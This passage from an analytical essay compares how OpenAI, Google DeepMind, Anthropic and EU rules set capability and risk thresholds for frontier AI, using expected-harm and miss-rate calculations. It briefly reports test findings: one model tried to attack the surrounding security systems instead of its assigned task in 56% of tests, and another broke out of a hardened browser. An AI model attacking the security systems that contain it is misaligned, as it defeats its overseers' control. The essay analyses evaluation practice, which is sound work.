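OpenAI had done something similar at the lower level with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it deployed in February 2026. It describes the model as "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity", a classification it chose as a precaution before establishing that the model met the definition.

Expected harm can justify adding safeguards after an inconclusive test, even when the capability is unlikely, because safeguards usually cost less than withholding the model. In an invented example, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards cost 2 units and prevent 90% of the harm, while withholding the model costs 20 units and prevents all of it.

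| Response | Expected loss if the chance of danger is *q* | Best when *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000*q* | below 0.22% |
| Release with safeguards | 2 + 100*q* | between 0.22% and 18% |
| Withhold | 20 | above 18% |

A developer who thought there was a 1% chance of danger should therefore add safeguards without waiting for proof. The table also shows that "cannot rule out" is too vague to guide the decision, because it fits both a 1% and a 50% chance of danger, which call for different responses in this example.

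#### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

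Even these successes don't settle whether the model can do the same in "many" critical systems. OpenAI gives no number for "many", so the final step was still a judgement. The precautions had already been in place for more than three weeks when OpenAI reached the new verdict. If it had waited for a positive finding before starting them, Astra's development would have continued under the weaker controls for that time.

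OpenAI used a different standard to decide on release, concluding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This standard is closer to expected harm than to error control because it concerns the harm that remains after safeguards, not the chance that a test misses a capability. OpenAI does not specify what probability or amount of harm would be low enough.

In response to the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. How much Astra's result shows depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI's announcement leaves out. With 20 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be about 14%, and with 100 it would be about 3%. Either bound would show a large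 improvement on 56%, but not that such attacks are rare enough for a model that millions of people use.

### Google's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) distinguishes more clearly between the test and the decision. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that could appear at lower capabilities.

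Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The alert is meant to go off early enough that the next full assessment takes place before a model reaches the critical level. The threshold has the same purpose as the lower warning level in Bova and colleagues' model. Google doesn't publish the probability that an alert goes off in time.

When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and what risk it poses. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company loosen a test after seeing an unfavorable result. Nobody can then state the test's miss rate in advance unless there is a rule for when the threshold may move.

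Google treats a model that reaches no level as an acceptable risk, so a missed capability at this stage leads straight to release. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google can still release it once the remaining risk is acceptable. Google considers how well the protections work, how widely it will offer the model, and how often similar harms have happened and how severe they were. These are mostly the inputs to an expected-harm calculation, but Google doesn't combine them in a formula. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

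Google also considers what other public models can do. If a similar model is already available with few protections, releasing another adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single decision, since expected harm should count only the harm that the decision causes, but it doesn't limit the total risk from many releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk. Each could call its own addition small, but the risk would rise to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

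Google's framework is less cautious than usual about elicitation when the capability is AI research itself. Google expects outsiders to try harder than its own testers to draw out most other dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence. This avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it can reveal a capability only after Google's researchers have begun to use it.

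#### What Google found for Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, applies version 3.1's categories to Google's newest model. According to the summary, reproduced by the blogger thezvi, Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The three thresholds are the first critical level for help with cyberattacks, the first critical level for information that would help someone cause biological harm, and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

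Google's claim is weaker than OpenAI's, because Google can't rule out that Argon is *approaching* the thresholds, while OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached one. Google added protections, which is what the alert thresholds are meant to prompt. But a model can be approaching a threshold and still be well short of it, so the wording gives outsiders little idea of how close Argon came.

The report was more definite about research automation. It found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, though models were automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

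thezvi sees a trend across the industry towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs a variety of tests and then decides how the results look as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails in one that only wants to appear safe. The practical decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, similarly concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

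A holistic judgement has a miss rate, even if nobody has measured it. An auditor could estimate it by giving the same panel of assessors unlabelled test results from several models, including a reference model known to have the capability, and counting how often the panel clears that model. This would be a positive control for the people who interpret the tests, though, as with other positive controls, a suitable reference model would be hard to find.

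### Anthropic's thresholds and ratings

Anthropic divides chemical and biological capabilities into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and in September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

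The assessment continues after a model crosses a threshold. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, protected the model's weights against theft and paid outsiders to find flaws. It then rated the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as "very low but not negligible".

The company's Risk Reports extend these ratings to other dangers. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, argues some of its claims in terms of expected harm but gives its conclusions as verbal ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, counts four threat models and finds none rated above "low". The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low".

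The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, because of a gap in the safeguards rather than the models' capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered its blocking classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A capability threshold would not reflect such a failure, but the rating did because it depends on the harm that could get past the safeguards. This is an advantage of assessing risk directly.

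#### How much a word can settle

Readers can't tell what probability "low" stands for. If it means that 1 model in 100 is catastrophic, procedure A in the running example has about 27 times the expected harm of procedure B. If it means 1 in 10,000, A's expected harm is only about 4% higher, and it would hardly matter which procedure a developer used. Readers can therefore tell from Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" that it is more worried than it was, but they can't tell whether it should test differently.

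Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong. METR, the testing organisation, reviewed the part of the February report that concerns models automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not accept that Anthropic's argument adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together in May. This kind of disagreement is hard to resolve without a number. If Anthropic had claimed a probability below 1 in 1,000, METR could have said which step in the argument made that figure too low, and by how much.

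By August the evidence on research automation had weakened. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic's reason is that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models, but it kept the rating at "low". The statement concerned Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 externally.

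A test that every strong model passes easily gives about the same result whether a new model is slightly or greatly more capable than the last one. The likelihood ratio between those possibilities is close to 1, so the result should barely change the assessor's odds. Anthropic had to rely more on other evidence and its starting assumptions. OpenAI moved to the more dangerous classification after very strong results from Astra. These decisions are not directly comparable, because OpenAI was classifying a capability and Anthropic was rating a risk that also depends on safeguards and the model's behavior. Still, a developer that required evidence to lower its estimate of danger would have treated a test that every strong model passes as a reason to raise the rating or build a new test.

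Anthropic's reports also discuss the benefits of its work as a leading AI company. A decision about releasing a model should take benefits into account, just as it should the harm from a false alarm. But the company is estimating the value of its own work, and outsiders can't tell how much that estimate affected the decision when neither the risk nor the benefit is quantified.

### What European rules require

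Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models, a company's measures against the gravest risks must "take into consideration their severity and probability", the two components of expected harm. For a separate category, high-risk AI systems, the Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", without giving a figure. It does set one precise threshold, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations counts as posing systemic risk. Companies whose models exceed this threshold face extra duties, but it is not used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

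The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A company may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for factors such as weak elicitation and later improvements to the model.

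The Code comes closest to error control in its safety margin, because companies must allow for misses, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the earlier example, testers needed about five times as many attempts to make up for an elicitation gap. A company could cite a smaller margin and still claim to have considered elicitation. The regulator can question that choice, but it has no published miss rate to compare the margin with.

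Regulators have some reason not to set a numerical limit on error rates. Tests change every few months, and a fixed 5% limit could produce perverse results because it would apply equally to harms of different severity. A regulator could set no limit and still ask each company to publish the miss rate at the boundary of every tier and the assumptions behind it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

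In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers should also say how much risk they will accept. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. In one of their examples, a company releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

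Other industries use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Two limits with a wide range between them might suit AI tests better than a single limit, since an inconclusive result could then call for more safeguards instead of a forced choice between safe and dangerous.

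Unlike minimising expected harm, a risk threshold only excludes options that are too risky and leaves the developer free to choose among the rest. In the running example, the chance that a model is catastrophic and gets released is 0.05% with procedure A, 0.001% with B and 0.6% with C. A limit of 0.01% would allow only B. Applying this limit requires the prior of 1 in 100, whereas a limit on the miss rate can be applied without it.

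Koessler and colleagues argue that writing the limit down before the decision helps prevent a company from judging a risk acceptable because it has already decided to release the model, and lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. A limit can be verbal, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", but they found that regulators in other industries very rarely use verbal limits.

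#### The objection from uncertainty

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks from AI well enough to compare them with a limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and add that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Google DeepMind's report on the older Gemini 3 Pro also calls estimates of harm or expected harm highly uncertain, though the company still uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention. For cyberattacks, it worked with experts to estimate what each step of past major attacks had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost.

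Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that risk threshold to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides what to do with a model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company will accept an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and that ten groups a year make a serious attempt. The model succeeds at the hard step with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the groups could manage all the other steps. The model then adds a yearly risk of about 10 × *f* × *p*, so the capability threshold is *p* = 0.0001/(10*f*).

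| Groups that could manage everything else | Capability threshold | Clean attempts for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 299 |

Experts could easily disagree about *f* by a factor of 100, and the amount of testing changes by the same factor. A company in a hurry would prefer the last row. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and suggests that someone other than the developer should also check the inputs.

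The objection doesn't favour using capability thresholds alone, though, because leaving out the estimate makes a threshold look more certain than it is. A company that tests for a rate of 1% without doing this calculation has still implicitly chosen the last row. If ten groups a year actually try and 1 in 10 could manage the rest, a model just below that threshold would add a 1% chance of an attack each year, a hundred times the stated limit.

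A company can also include its uncertainty in the calculation. If it considers the three rows equally likely, it should use the average fraction, which is 3.7%. The capability threshold is then about 0.027%, and testers need about 11,100 clean attempts. This threshold is much closer to the strictest row's than to the loosest row's, because most of the average comes from the possibility that many groups could manage the rest. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to set a stricter capability threshold, provided that the company accepts averaging over the three rows. A company that doesn't could use the strictest row, which requires no probabilities but nearly three times as many attempts.
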